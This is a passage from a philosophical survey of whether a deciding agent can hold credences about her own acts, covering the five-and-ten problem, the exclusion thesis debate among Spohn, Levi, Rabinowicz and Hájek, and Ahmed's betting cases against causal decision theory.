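An agent that uses probabilities has a similar problem. Suppose Ruth gets $5 for raising her hand and $10 for keeping it down. She is certain of her laws (D) and the past hypothesis (H). Together they entail that she raises her hand (A), so P(A) = 1 and P(not A) = 0.

EDT values keeping her hand down by averaging over outcomes with the weights

P(S|not A) = P(S & not A) / P(not A) = 0/0,

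which are undefined. Ruth can't compare the two options, because one of them has no value. If her procedure for making decisions skips options without a value, she raises her hand, collects $5, and was right to be certain that she would. CDT doesn't divide by P(not A), but if a dependency hypothesis K includes D and H, its formula requires a value for "not A & K", which is impossible.

Certainty about D alone doesn't cause this problem, because both options have well-defined values as long as Ruth is unsure about H. The problem can also arise without physics. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a standard Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so it already knows its action if it knows its own source code.

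### Exploring at random

Even if the agent has an expectation about the option it never takes, that expectation may be wrong, and the agent will get no evidence against it. Garrabrant describes such a case in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), where the agent gets its expectations from logical induction, which prices sentences as if they were shares. A trader with most of the money in the market bets that the payoff will be bad if the agent takes the $10. The agent therefore takes the $5, which cancels the bet, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet next time.

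One remedy is for the agent to take each action occasionally, with some small probability ε. Its credence in every action is then above zero, and it learns what happens when it takes the options it would otherwise neglect. Garrabrant's agent learns to take the $10 almost every time. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, since otherwise it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

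An agent that makes many decisions will eventually explore something disastrous, such as shutting itself off. Exploring can also mislead it, because the result of an action may depend on whether others could predict the action. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an exploring agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A random theft may go unpunished, because the interviewer can't predict it or considers it an anomaly. The agent would then have evidence that stealing is profitable, but an agent that stole as a matter of policy wouldn't get the job.

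Ruth could explore while remaining certain of D, as long as she doesn't know the state of her randomizer. If her world is deterministic, the randomizer is also subject to D. So if she were certain of both D and H, she would know whether she was about to explore, and one of her act credences would be zero again.

An agent could perhaps be uncertain about its action without ever exploring. In the discussion of *Decision Theory*, a commenter suggests giving every action at least an infinitesimal probability, greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Events this improbable never happen, but the agent no longer divides by zero. Garrabrant replies with a case in which the agent has a twin with the same source code, and both get nothing if they choose differently. The agent is uncertain about its own choice, but by Löb's theorem it proves that its twin takes the $5, and therefore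 that taking the $10 would pay nothing. The commenter denies that it could prove this, because the twin's choice is just as uncertain. Garrabrant's point is that the proposal separates the agent from its environment, and that line is easy to draw in the wrong place.

### Doing what you have proved you won't do

Vladimir Nesov suggested a rule called "playing chicken with the universe" for proof-searching agents. Before it considers payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take a particular action. If it can, it takes that action immediately.

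An agent with a sound proof system never has to apply this perverse-sounding rule. If the agent proved that it wouldn't take the $10, it would take the $10, and its system would have proved a falsehood. So no such proof exists, and the agent can't derive "if I take the $10, I get $0" from the fact that it won't take the $10. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for a class of simple agents that know their own search order, only a search strategy equivalent to this rule guarantees the best available payoff.

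Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfactory, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge. An agent able to rewrite its source code might not keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities, because an agent that immediately takes any action to which it assigns probability 0 may just end up assigning such actions infinitesimal probabilities instead. Garrabrant mentions that the rule could also fail if the agent's theorem prover doesn't draw every consequence of what it has proved. It might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take the $5", and that would be enough to complete the spurious argument.

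If Ruth adopted this rule, she would be a counterpredictive device that responds to her own certainties. She could still be certain of D, but only if she never succeeded in using it to predict her choice. If she were also certain of H, she would be certain that she will raise her hand, and the rule would make her keep it down. So she can't reliably follow the rule while being both certain and right about D and H.

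### Conditional credences without the ratio

Hájek and others reject the definition of P(X|A) as a ratio. They regard conditional credence as basic, so it can have a value even if P(A) = 0. This is plausible in some ordinary cases. The probability that a perfectly fair spinner stops at exactly twelve o'clock is zero, but it still makes sense to say that it will be pointing up if it does.

In a discussion of *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, a commenter claims that a procedure like EDT could avoid the five-and-ten problem if it used conditional credences of this kind. Ruth could then remain certain of D and H, and of the act they entail, and still have expectations about keeping her hand down. This is the only remedy so far that lets her keep all her physical beliefs.

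But these conditional credences can't all agree with her physics. Since D, H and not A are inconsistent, a coherent Ruth has to have

P(D & H|not A) = 0.

When she supposes that she keeps her hand down, she has to give up her laws, her opinion about 1900, or some combination of the two. Her unconditional credences don't determine which, because they give probability zero to every world where she keeps her hand down. They also don't guarantee a sensible expectation about the money. If she regards the payment rule as a contingent fact, she can coherently expect to get nothing under that supposition, even though she is certain of the rule. She no longer divides by zero, but she needs some other reason to expect the $10.

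For an agent that knows its source code, taking the other bill is logically impossible, because a program has only one output on a given input. Supposing that it does means reasoning from a contradiction, which ordinary probability theory has no rules for.

### Taylor's proposal

Jessica Taylor proposed "subjective implication decision theory", in which an agent works out what its beliefs imply about each option and takes the one with the best implied result. Suppose the agent can choose a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It believes that it runs on a computer C, that C obeys the laws of physics, and that C controls an arm that picks up a bill. The agent infers that if it chooses the $10, C will pick up the $10, so it will get $10, and likewise that choosing the $5 will get it $5. It therefore takes the $10, and it doesn't have to predict its choice first.

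This lets the agent believe that C is deterministic. Its options are open only in the sense that it doesn't yet know which one C will carry out. In *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Taylor calls this kind of view "counterfactual nonrealism", because it denies that there is any fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. One drawback is that the view makes it hard to judge other agents' choices, because for someone who has already worked out what C does, every "if" sentence about the option C doesn't take is automatically true.

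The agent itself is in the same position if it works out its action too early. Taylor accepts that it may then do whatever it was certain it would do, because it can prove that the alternative is terrible. She thinks an agent of this type probably has to play chicken with the universe. So her theory lets an agent believe in deterministic physics, but it doesn't help an agent that has already deduced its action.

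Taylor now prefers an alternative. Suppose a robot learns that its source code is "A", does X, and later confirms by simulation that A outputs X. Taylor argues that if the robot had done Y, its source code would have been something else, such as "B", and it would have seen "B" when it looked. The robot can therefore consider doing Y without contradiction, even if it has proved that A outputs X. Different code implies that the programmers did something different, which implies a difference before that, and so on back in time. Taylor expects the chain to end in things like different laws of physics, initial conditions or random events. On this view, D or H would have been false if Ruth had kept her hand down.

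The commenter who defended basic conditional credences doubts that this leads to good decisions. For example, a robot might have repeatedly chosen between left and right and always received $10 for going left. The most plausible worlds in which its code makes it go right might be very unusual ones, where going right pays $100. The robot would then go right for reasons unrelated to its actual situation.

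### Is a little doubt enough?

An agent can make a similar mistake with ordinary credences greater than zero. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is confident it will take the left path. It expects to go right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits, in which case it would be insane, with many other bad consequences. If it always goes left for this reason, it is reasoning badly, since going right might be safe for an undamaged agent.

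With some invented numbers, Ruth's choice works the same way. She is 99.9% sure that she will raise her hand for $5. Of the remaining 0.001, 0.0009 goes to a stroke that paralyses her arm, which she considers as bad as losing $1,000, and 0.0001 goes to deliberately keeping her hand down. Every conditional credence is defined, and the EDT value of keeping her hand down is

0.9 × ($10 − $1,000) + 0.1 × $10 = −$890.

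Raising her hand is worth $5, so she raises it, although she would get $10 if she deliberately kept it down. She can avoid this mistake by conditioning on deciding to keep her hand down, rather than on her hand staying down, because a stroke wouldn't cause that decision. This wouldn't help the agent with the cosmic ray, because the ray's damage affects its decision.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that a little uncertainty often doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem. They are replying to people who think the problem is unrealistic because no embedded agent could be certain of its source code, its hardware or the laws of nature. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the problem can still go through the spurious reasoning within that 95%, and the remaining possibilities may not support reasonable expectations.

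It matters what Ruth is uncertain about. Suppose her credences in D and H are both 0.99. Then P(D & H) is at least 0.98, and since D and H together entail that she raises her hand, her credence that she will keep it down is at most 0.02. Her expectations about keeping it down therefore come entirely from worlds where she is wrong about the laws or the past.

If most of this credence goes to worlds where D is true and H is false, there may be no problem. The state in 1900 might have differed from the one Ruth expects only in microscopic details that lead her, still healthy, to keep her hand down and collect $10. But if the credence goes to worlds where D is false, her expectations depend on how she thinks the world behaves when her laws fail, and she may have no good reason to expect the usual payment.

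Ruth can therefore be certain of D and still compare her options sensibly, as long as she is ignorant enough about the past, as any human is. A program that knows its own source code can't rely on that ignorance, because uncertainty about the physical world doesn't change what the code outputs. The program may not have worked out its output yet, but Demski and Garrabrant warn that agents that don't know every logical truth can still run into the same problem.

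## Does a person who is deciding have credences about her own options?

The five-and-ten problem arises because an agent becomes certain of its action before it has chosen. Some philosophers think this can't properly happen to a person, because someone still deciding has no credences about her options, or at least shouldn't have any. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of this view, which is called the exclusion thesis. On the weak version, a person who is choosing doesn't give any of her options probability 0 or 1. On the strong version, she doesn't give them any probabilities.

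Under the weak version, Ruth can be certain of her laws (D) as long as she isn't also certain whether the world in 1900 was in a state that leads to a raised hand (H). The strong version would also rule out the credence of 0.9 that she gets from her record. Its best-known defenders are Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi. Levi does allow Ruth to have credences about choices she will face next week, and onlookers to have credences about what she will do today.

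### Betting on one's own hand

Decision theorists often measure credences by bets. Suppose Ruth would be equally willing to buy or sell a $90 ticket that pays $200 if it rains tomorrow. Her betting rate for rain is the price divided by the prize, or 0.45, and this approach treats that rate as her credence. For modest sums, the rate stays the same if we halve both the price and the prize.

Spohn argued in 1977 that this method fails for a person's own options. Suppose Ruth prefers to keep her hand down, and would need to gain more than $4 to raise it. Someone offers her a ticket that costs $10 and pays $15 if she raises her hand. She buys it and raises her hand, because she gains $5. If the ticket instead costs $4 and pays $6, she turns it down, because she would gain only $2. The betting rate is two-thirds in both cases, but she accepts one bet and rejects the other. Her choice depends on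 the net gain, so it shows how strongly she prefers to keep her hand down, not how likely she thinks she is to raise it.

Rabinowicz, whose reconstruction of the argument uses similar figures, objects that an agent who buys the ticket has not thereby decided to raise her hand. If she buys the $10 ticket and then keeps her hand down, she loses $6 overall, even counting the $4. Let q be her credence that she would raise her hand after buying the ticket. Buying is then worth 5q − 6(1 − q) dollars, which is more than $4 only if q is above 10/11. So her willingness to bet depends on a prediction about herself. Spohn's argument needs her to be certain that she will act rationally. But if she is certain of that and can see which option is rational, she is certain what she will do, which even the weak thesis forbids.

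Rabinowicz then strengthens the argument. Before anyone offers Ruth the $10 ticket, she thinks she will probably keep her hand down. The offer gives her a reason to raise it, so she now thinks she probably will. Since the offer changes her credence, we can't infer her earlier credence from her response to it.

This version may also rule out credences about her future actions, because a bet on what she will do next week would give her a new motive too. A defender can answer that we should measure her credence about next week by a bet that she forgets as soon as she makes it. Such a bet can't measure a credence about a present choice, because she makes the bet and the choice together and has no time to forget.

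Rabinowicz accepts that the argument works if credences are just betting rates, and concludes that they aren't. Hájek agrees, and gives an example that doesn't involve choosing between options. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, his confidence would drop sharply, because he would lie awake worrying about it. The bet would be a bad measure of the confidence he had before anyone offered it.

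There may even be a bet that measures Ruth's credence without disturbing it. Suppose she can agree to trade a ticket that pays $10 if she raises her hand, with no idea whether the other party will make her buy it or sell it. The agreement gives her no motive to move her hand either way. If she judges the agreement by the worse of its two expected outcomes, she accepts only at a price of exactly $10 times her credence. With a credence of 0.6, she accepts at $6 but not at $5, since she might have to sell the ticket for $5 when she considers it worth $6. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so completely ignorant about what the other party will demand, so this method could measure few credences.

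### Levi's argument from vacuous principles

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, has Ruth choose her bet and her act together. Suppose she now prefers to raise her hand, and a ticket pays $10 if she does. She has four options, since she can raise her hand or not and buy the ticket or not. If the ticket costs $9.99, buying it and raising her hand leaves her a cent better off than raising her hand without buying it. She also gains at any other price below $10, so her fair price is $10 and her betting rate is 1. If betting rates are credences, she is certain that she will raise her hand.

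Levi then applies the weak thesis. He thinks that if Ruth is certain she won't keep her hand down, keeping it down is no longer an option for her. The only option left is the one she prefers, and the same would be true of every choice she makes. Principles of rational choice would never exclude anything, because the inferior options would already be gone. Levi wants principles that sometimes exclude an option, so he gives up act credences.

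Levi doesn't claim to have shown that act credences are incoherent, and he corrects Rabinowicz for describing his argument that way. Ruth can coherently have such credences if she doesn't use them to set betting rates and calculate expected values. She can also coherently accept that principles of choice never rule out any option. Levi acknowledges that he hadn't explicitly said in earlier presentations that his argument assumes credences are betting rates.

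Rabinowicz objects that being willing to do two things together doesn't mean being willing to do either by itself. A driver behind a slow car may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but she won't want to accelerate if she doubts that she will change lanes. Similarly, if Ruth has any doubt that she will raise her hand, she shouldn't pay $10 for a ticket that pays at most $10. Levi replies that buying the ticket and raising her hand is one of Ruth's options, so she can't doubt that she will do it if she chooses it. To consider the ticket by itself, she would have to treat raising her hand as outside her control, and then she would no longer be deliberating about whether to raise it.

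This reply shows that Ruth's hand will move as she chooses, but she may be unsure what she will choose. Hájek argues that a rational person needn't be certain that she will choose rationally, because she has only ordinary, fallible evidence for it. Even if she is certain of that, she may not know yet which option is best, and finding out is often why she deliberates. He adds that she can be certain that she won't do something and still be able to do it. A diner who is certain that he will order the red wine can still order the white. If "available" means only "compatible with what the diner is certain of", the white wine isn't available to him, but principles of choice can still usefully confirm that the red is better.

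### What use is an act credence?

Spohn's simpler argument is that act credences play no part in choosing. Ruth considers what each option would lead to and how much she would like the results, then takes the option she likes most, however probable it was. A theory of choice therefore has no reason to include the probability that she will take a given option. Levi agrees and calls such credences "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

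The EDT formula supports this up to a point. Let A be the act of raising her hand. If Ruth halves her credence in A and also halves P(S & A) for every state S, the conditional credences P(S|A) don't change, so raising her hand is worth the same. In a passage quoted in the online post *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, the philosopher James Joyce says that act credences "wash out" of expected utility in both EDT and CDT. Ruth can't use either theory to argue that she should raise her hand because she probably will.

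The post describes Bob, who enjoys defying predictions. If he predicts that he will stay at home, he has some reason to go out, and taking this into account isn't a fallacy. But his prediction affects his choice as a friend's would, by changing how much he enjoys the outcome, and it still isn't one of the weights in the average.

CDT can still need act credences when Ruth's act is evidence about which dependency hypothesis is true. Hájek, who credits Brian Hedden with the point, notes that if Ruth has no credences about her options in such a case, she can't have credences in those hypotheses, and the formula can't assign her options any value. Her credences about her options don't affect the choice in Newcomb's problem, but they do in Psycho Insurance, where the value of not pressing the button depends on how likely she thinks it is that the predictor foresaw a press.

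Levi is happy to accept consequences like this. He argues that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem at all, because of how people describe the predictor. Suppose the agent thinks that if the predictor forecast one box she is 99% likely to take one, and that if he forecast two boxes she is 99% likely to take two. EDT needs the reverse probabilities, those of each forecast given each choice. To get them she needs a credence in the forecast itself, and this gives her a credence in her choice. If she thinks the predictor is 99% reliable in both directions, with F for a forecast of one box and A for taking one box, she has two equations:

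P(A) = 0.99 × P(F) + 0.01 × (1 − P(F))
P(F) = 0.99 × P(A) + 0.01 × (1 − P(A)).

Their only solution is P(A) = P(F) = 0.5, so she has a definite act credence without asking what she will do. Rabinowicz points out that conditional credences in both directions can have this effect, and describes how to avoid it. An evidential theory needs only the probabilities of the forecasts given her choices. If she takes these as basic and leaves the probabilities of her choices given the forecasts undefined, she can apply EDT to Newcomb's problem without any act credence.

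Ruth could have act credences even if they are useless in choosing. Hájek quotes Edward Elliott's comparison with utilities. In standard decision theory, how much you want it to rain plays no part in choosing whether to take an umbrella, because the choice doesn't affect the rain, but nobody infers that you don't care whether it rains. Rabinowicz adds that Ruth may have had an act credence an hour ago, for good reasons, and that starting to deliberate doesn't undermine those reasons. The credence might even save her time by letting her avoid thinking hard about unattractive options that she is unlikely to take.

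### Beliefs that make themselves true

Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, accepts that act credences don't help justify an act, but argues that nobody could make a deliberate decision without them. Ruth can't regard herself as entirely free to raise her hand unless she believes that deciding to raise it will make it go up. She also can't reach a decision without forming beliefs about what she is deciding. If she is 0.7 confident that she will decide to raise her hand, and certain that it will go up if and only if she decides to raise it, she must be 0.7 confident that it will go up.

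Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, point out that if conditional credences are basic, Ruth can be certain that her hand will go up *if* she decides to raise it without having any credence that she will decide to. They think Joyce's main reason for giving her such a credence is his picture of deliberation, which he shares with David Velleman. On this picture, Ruth becomes more confident that she will decide to raise her hand as raising it looks better to her, and once she is certain, she has decided. Unlike a belief that it will be sunny, her belief about her decision helps to make itself true, so her growing confidence is evidence in its own favour rather than wishful thinking. Joyce therefore thinks that, while she deliberates, she may ignore other evidence about what she is likely to do, such as what she has done in the past.

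Frank Ramsey, who developed the measurement of belief by bets in the 1920s, disagreed. He thought that a person makes her present act true rather than trying to find out whether it is true. Liu and Price compare his model to a bank of switches, one for each bet the person may accept or decline. How she sets them reveals her credences about everything else, but no switch measures her credence about how she is now setting a switch.

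Liu and Price think that Joyce and Ramsey differ mostly in vocabulary. Both recognize that Ruth, by deliberating, forms a state about her own act that doesn't have to follow her earlier evidence. Joyce calls this state a kind of belief, while Ramsey calls it an intention and allows a belief about the act only after the intention exists. Levi would hardly deny that a free person can form intentions, so his dispute with Joyce is also partly about whether forming one counts as predicting.

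This is a convincing account of Joyce, but it fits Rabinowicz and Hájek less well. They defend ordinary credence based on evidence, such as Ruth's credence of 0.9, and think she can keep it while she deliberates.

### Looking through the question

Hájek and Rabinowicz both object that, on the strong thesis, Ruth loses her credence of 0.9 when she begins to deliberate, even though she has learned nothing that counts against it. According to Hájek, the credence then returns as certainty when she finishes. On the standard Bayesian picture, credences change only in response to evidence.

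In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common in anyone who takes time to think. Their example is a detective, Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler was the murderer. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still working out what it means. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75% confident, but she hasn't reached a new figure either. Her old credence may remain in her memory, but whether we should still call it her credence is partly a question about words.

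Unlike Marple, however, Ruth may have no new evidence to digest. Liu and Price explain why deliberation is different using what the philosopher Richard Moran and others call transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examine your mind, because you answer the question about your belief by finding out whether it is raining. Moran extends this to action. When Ruth asks herself what she is going to do with her hand, she normally considers the reasons for raising it and then makes up her mind, and she knows what she will do because she has decided.

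Suppose the owner of a guesthouse asks whether you will have toast this morning and whether you expect to order toast tomorrow. You answer the first question by deciding and the second by predicting. If she asks instead whether you will have toast and whether you expect to order it *this morning*, the second question seems to repeat the first. Liu and Price think that someone who takes responsibility for her choice answers the question about her expectations by choosing, which rules out answering it from evidence. They don't attribute this to a lack of time or attention, since an assistant on your phone could fix that by predicting your order.

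Transparency explains how people normally answer such questions, but it doesn't show that Ruth's evidence-based estimate no longer exists. Liu and Price accept that she could store her old credence, or that we could count a person and her phone as one extended agent with act credences. Hájek notes that people have many credences they aren't thinking about. He reports that Price has since suggested that a deliberating person may have act credences, but "muted" ones that don't guide her choice. Hájek welcomes this as a retreat, because a muted credence is still a credence. The remaining disagreement, about what Ruth may do with her 0.9 while she decides, is smaller than the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" suggests.

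### A marathon and a lottery

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova thinks Hájek relies on examples that are too easy, such as choosing a wine. Following the philosopher Berislav Marušić, she imagines someone who wants to run a marathon but has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Believing she will keep this one goes against her evidence, but if she believes she probably won't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run the marathon.

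In a second version, the runner is sure to train, but there is only a 30% chance that the organizers will draw her name in a lottery for places. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. Vavova thinks the runner herself should see them differently, since she controls whether she trains but not whether she wins the lottery. If she treats her laziness as another obstacle, like an unlucky draw, she makes a factual mistake and may cause her own failure.

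Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out. The runner should still consider her record, just as a smoker who ignores how hard it is to quit will probably plan badly and fail. Vavova tentatively suggests that the runner could be more confident of success than the objective chance of 30%, or could treat her record as weaker evidence than the lottery odds. The first suggestion violates the widely accepted principle that credences should match known chances. If people like her succeed 30% of the time, it would also lead her to accept bets on herself that lose money on average. On Vavova's account, the complication matters only to the extent that the act is difficult, so it hardly affects whether Ruth can have a credence about raising her hand.

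Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, also looks for a middle position, and he starts from a situation close to Ruth's. He wants to model an agent who regards herself as both a decision-maker and a part of nature. She has to reason about herself in the same way as about everything else, so he can't exempt her acts from having probabilities. He asks which facts she considers herself to control. On his account, she takes herself to control a set of alternatives if her probabilities for them track how desirable she finds them, which he calls "desirability tracking".

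For example, if Ruth's credence that she will raise her hand rises and falls with how much she wants to raise it, she sees her hand as under her control. Her credence that it will rain doesn't vary with how much she wants rain, so she doesn't see the rain as under her control. On this view, a deliberating person can have credences about her own acts, as Hájek holds, and her relation to those acts is special, as Levi holds.

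An act credence derived from physics could also track how much the agent wants to perform the act. Ruth's evidence includes what she wants. If most of the microstates that fit her evidence lead to whichever movement she prefers, she will derive a high probability for that movement, and the probability will change if her preference does. But if half of those microstates lead to a raised hand whatever she wants, her credence stays at 0.5. It doesn't track her preference, so she can't cite tracking as a reason to think that she controls her hand.

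### From the hand to 1900

The betting and uselessness arguments apply equally to a credence from physics and to one from memory. Wherever the credence comes from, a bet on whether Ruth raises her hand changes what raising it is worth to her, and the credence has no direct role in evaluating her options. Transparency counts even more strongly against the credence from physics. Liu and Price exclude a theoretical credence about a present act, based on evidence. A half-formed intention can still be a credence in Joyce's sense, but a number calculated from the laws and the state of the world in 1900 doesn't come from weighing reasons for raising her hand.

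The exclusion also spreads beyond her hand. According to Rabinowicz, Spohn and Levi both extend the strong thesis to every event that is probabilistically dependent on the options. If E is such an event, the rules of probability imply

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E|not A)] / [P(E|A) − P(E|not A)].

So if Ruth has a credence in E, and a credence in E given each option, she already has a credence in A.

Now let E be H, the proposition about 1900. If Ruth is certain of D, her credence in H fixes her credence in A, and if she is nearly certain, it still limits her credence in A to a narrow range. So if the strong thesis rules out even a narrow range, and she remains confident of D, she can't have a credence in H while she deliberates.

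She also can't spread her credence evenly over the possible microstates in 1900, because this would give her a credence in the ones that lead to a raised hand, even if nobody could calculate it. She can still have opinions about facts in 1900 that have nothing to do with her hand, such as how many people lived in London.

A gap in Ruth's credences about her own acts can also create a gap in her credences about the laws. When she had credence 0.7 in L1 and 0.3 in L2, her credence in L1 would have become 0.875 if she raised her hand and 0.4375 if she didn't. The formula then gives P(A) = (0.7 − 0.4375)/(0.875 − 0.4375) = 0.6. If she may not have credence 0.6 in the act, she may not have credence 0.7 in L1 either, as long as she keeps the two conditional credences.

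The strong thesis has an odd consequence. Suppose an archive contains an enormous list of possible states of the world in 1900, and Ruth is 50% confident that the actual state is on it. She then learns that the list contains exactly those states that lead, under D, to her raising her hand today. She has no record of similar choices, so this gives her no evidence about whether the actual state is on the list. The strong thesis still requires her to give up her credence until she decides whether to raise her hand. Hájek has a similar objection about identity. Someone could have well-founded credences about what a certain agent will do, then have to give them up when he discovers that he is that agent.

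A defender can accept this consequence. Liu and Price say that if Marple thinks a guilty butler would probably kill again, her credence that he will kill again is suspended along with her credence that he is guilty. Ruth's credence about 1900 could likewise be suspended until she decides, when she would learn about both her hand and 1900. But Marple still has to assess new evidence to answer both of her questions, whereas Ruth does not investigate 1900 by deliberating. A physicist in the next room can also keep a credence in H the whole time.

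Rabinowicz suggests a milder interpretation. Perhaps one part of the mind assesses evidence and another chooses, and deliberation hides some assessments from the part that chooses. Ruth would still have credences in H and A, but she couldn't use them in choosing. Her opinion about 1900 then wouldn't strangely disappear when she deliberates. Rabinowicz still asks why these credences need to be hidden if, as Spohn thinks, they wouldn't affect the choice anyway.

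### Are acts evidence about the past?

Another way to save Ruth's credence in H is to deny that what she does now is evidence about the past. Ramsey wrote that any present volition is, for the person who has it, irrelevant to any past event. Liu and Price quote a similar remark by Price from 1993, that we treat free actions as probabilistically independent of everything except their effects. If this is correct, EDT also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor's forecast is in the past, so the agent's choice can't be evidence about it.

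Arif Ahmed examines the arguments for this requirement in the last chapter of *Evidence, Decision and Causality* and, according to Schwarz, finds none of them convincing. The best one starts from the claim that, while you are deliberating, asking what you will do is equivalent to asking what you should do. If the past were evidence about what you will do, it would then also have to be relevant to what you should do. But when a gambling addict who is deciding whether to gamble remembers that she has often given in, her history suggests that she will give in again, though it isn't a reason to do so.

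Ahmed responds that "I will gamble" can express either a prediction or an intention. Only when it expresses an intention should the answer be unaffected by facts about the past that give no reasons. Liu and Price draw a similar distinction between predicting and deciding, but they add that a person who is deliberating can answer only by deciding.

Schwarz isn't sure about Ahmed's response, but he rejects the argument anyway. When the addict begins to deliberate, her history can reasonably influence what she expects to do, so the two questions clearly aren't equivalent then. They are closer to equivalent once she has made up her mind, but if she doubts her own rationality, she may still expect to do something she thinks she shouldn't.

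He also thinks the example misses the main issue, because the addict knows her history, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem only considers a hypothesis about the forecast. The hypothesis that a reliable predictor forecast one box makes it likely that she will take one box, but it gives her no reason to do so, and since it is only a hypothesis, it doesn't push her towards it. Schwarz agrees with Ahmed that the independence requirement is implausible and unmotivated.

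For someone in Ruth's position, the requirement also conflicts with her physics. Suppose her credence in H is 0.5 whichever option she supposes she takes. D and A together imply H, so P(D|A) can't be higher than P(H|A), which is 0.5. D and not A together imply that H is false, so P(D|not A) can't be higher than 0.5 either. Either way, she has to consider her laws at least as likely to be false as true. If her credence in H is 0.9 instead, her credence in D can be as high as 0.9 supposing she raises her hand, but at most 0.1 supposing she keeps it down.

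This calculation doesn't use Ruth's credence that she will raise her hand, so a defender of the exclusion thesis can't avoid the result by denying that she has one. If Ruth treats her choice as no evidence about 1900, she must give up her confidence in D on the supposition of at least one of her options.

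## Which arguments against causal decision theory use such a credence?

Under causal decision theory (CDT), Ruth can accept that her choice is evidence about the world in 1900, but she should disregard such evidence when she compares her options, because nothing she does now can affect what happened then. Arif Ahmed and Adam Elga have devised decision problems in which this policy seems to make her choose badly. Most of these problems don't depend on her credence that she will raise her hand. If they did, a causal decision theorist could dismiss them by arguing that she has no such credence while she deliberates.

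### Betting on the Past

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed describes a woman who must choose between two bets on a proposition about the distant past. In a version with Ruth as the bettor, G is the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900 was one that, together with her laws D, entails that she keeps her hand down. (Ahmed uses Christmas Day, 10 million BC.) The past hypothesis H is the corresponding proposition about raising her hand. If D is true, then G is true if Ruth keeps her hand down and H is true if she raises it. She accepts Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by keeping it down.

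| | G true | G false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 (keep hand down) | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Ruth can't influence the world in 1900, so CDT gives G the same weight for both bets. If g is her credence in G, the bets are worth

Bet 1: 10g − (1 − g) = 11g − 1 dollars
Bet 2: g − 10(1 − g) = 11g − 10 dollars.

Ruth doesn't need a value for g to see that Bet 1 is worth $9 more than Bet 2, because it pays $9 more in each column of the table. Decision theorists would say that Bet 1 dominates Bet 2.

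Ahmed reaches the same result with a version of CDT that evaluates each option by what would happen if the agent took it. To determine this, the philosopher David Lewis considered the possible worlds where she takes the option and which are otherwise most like the actual world. On his account, these worlds share the actual world's history until shortly before she acts. Then a "small miracle", such as the firing of a neuron that doesn't fire in the actual world, leads her to act differently. The year 1900 would therefore be the same whether Ruth raised her hand or kept it down, so G would be true in both cases or in neither.

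Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends Bet 2. If Ruth is certain of D, she is certain that G is true if she keeps her hand down and false if she raises it. She expects to win $1 conditional on taking Bet 2, and to lose $1 conditional on taking Bet 1.

If she is less than certain of D, EDT's advice depends on how confident she is. Suppose her choice is no evidence about whether D is true and, if D is false, no evidence about G either. Then her credence in G is exactly P(D) higher given that she keeps her hand down than given that she raises it. Bet 2 has the higher value if 11 × P(D) exceeds 9, so EDT recommends it only if P(D) is above about 0.82.

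Ahmed thinks Ruth should obviously take Bet 2. If D is true, a bookmaker could take a dollar from anyone who raised her hand, as often as she was willing to play. Bet 1 pays $10 only if G is true and Ruth raises her hand anyway. That is impossible if D is true, so by taking Bet 1 she would be betting against the physics she accepts.

Ahmed compares the causal decision theorist's mistake to a mistake in betting on tennis. Suppose an oracle reveals that Federer will win 95% of his future matches against Nadal, but that Nadal will win all of those on clay. Someone betting on a clay-court match should ignore the 95%. In his view, causal decision theory similarly ranks Ruth's options by how they do across many possible worlds, even though she has better information about how they do in the actual one.

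This kind of problem can also arise when the laws are indeterministic. In a simplified version of another of Ahmed's examples, the laws make some past state Q 20% likely given that the agent takes the first of two bets and 80% likely given that she takes the second. The first bet wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false, while the second wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. CDT favours the first bet because it pays $2 more either way. EDT favours the second because its expected value, given that she takes it, is $0.20, compared with −$0.20 for the first.

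### Betting on the Laws

Ahmed had published a companion problem in *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013). This time Ruth endorses D by raising her hand and denies D by keeping it down. She only wants to be right, so being right is worth 1 to her and being wrong is worth 0. She has credence 0.99 in D, so it seems clear that she should endorse it.

Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, explain how CDT can nevertheless recommend that she deny it. They use Lewis's account of what would happen if she chose differently. Suppose D is true and Ruth endorses it. If she had denied it instead, the past would have been the same, but a small miracle, which violates D, would have led her to deny it. D would then have been false and her denial correct. The table applies this reasoning to each situation she might be in.

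| Ruth's actual situation | If she endorsed D | If she denied D |
|---|---|---|
| D is true and she endorses it | she would be right | she would be right, because D would be false |
| D is true and she denies it | she would be wrong, because D would be false | she would be wrong |
| D is false | she would be wrong | she would be right |

Endorsing D is never better than denying it, and denying it is better if D is false. With A for raising her hand, the values under this version of CDT are

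endorse: P(D & A)
deny: P(D & A) + 1 − P(D).

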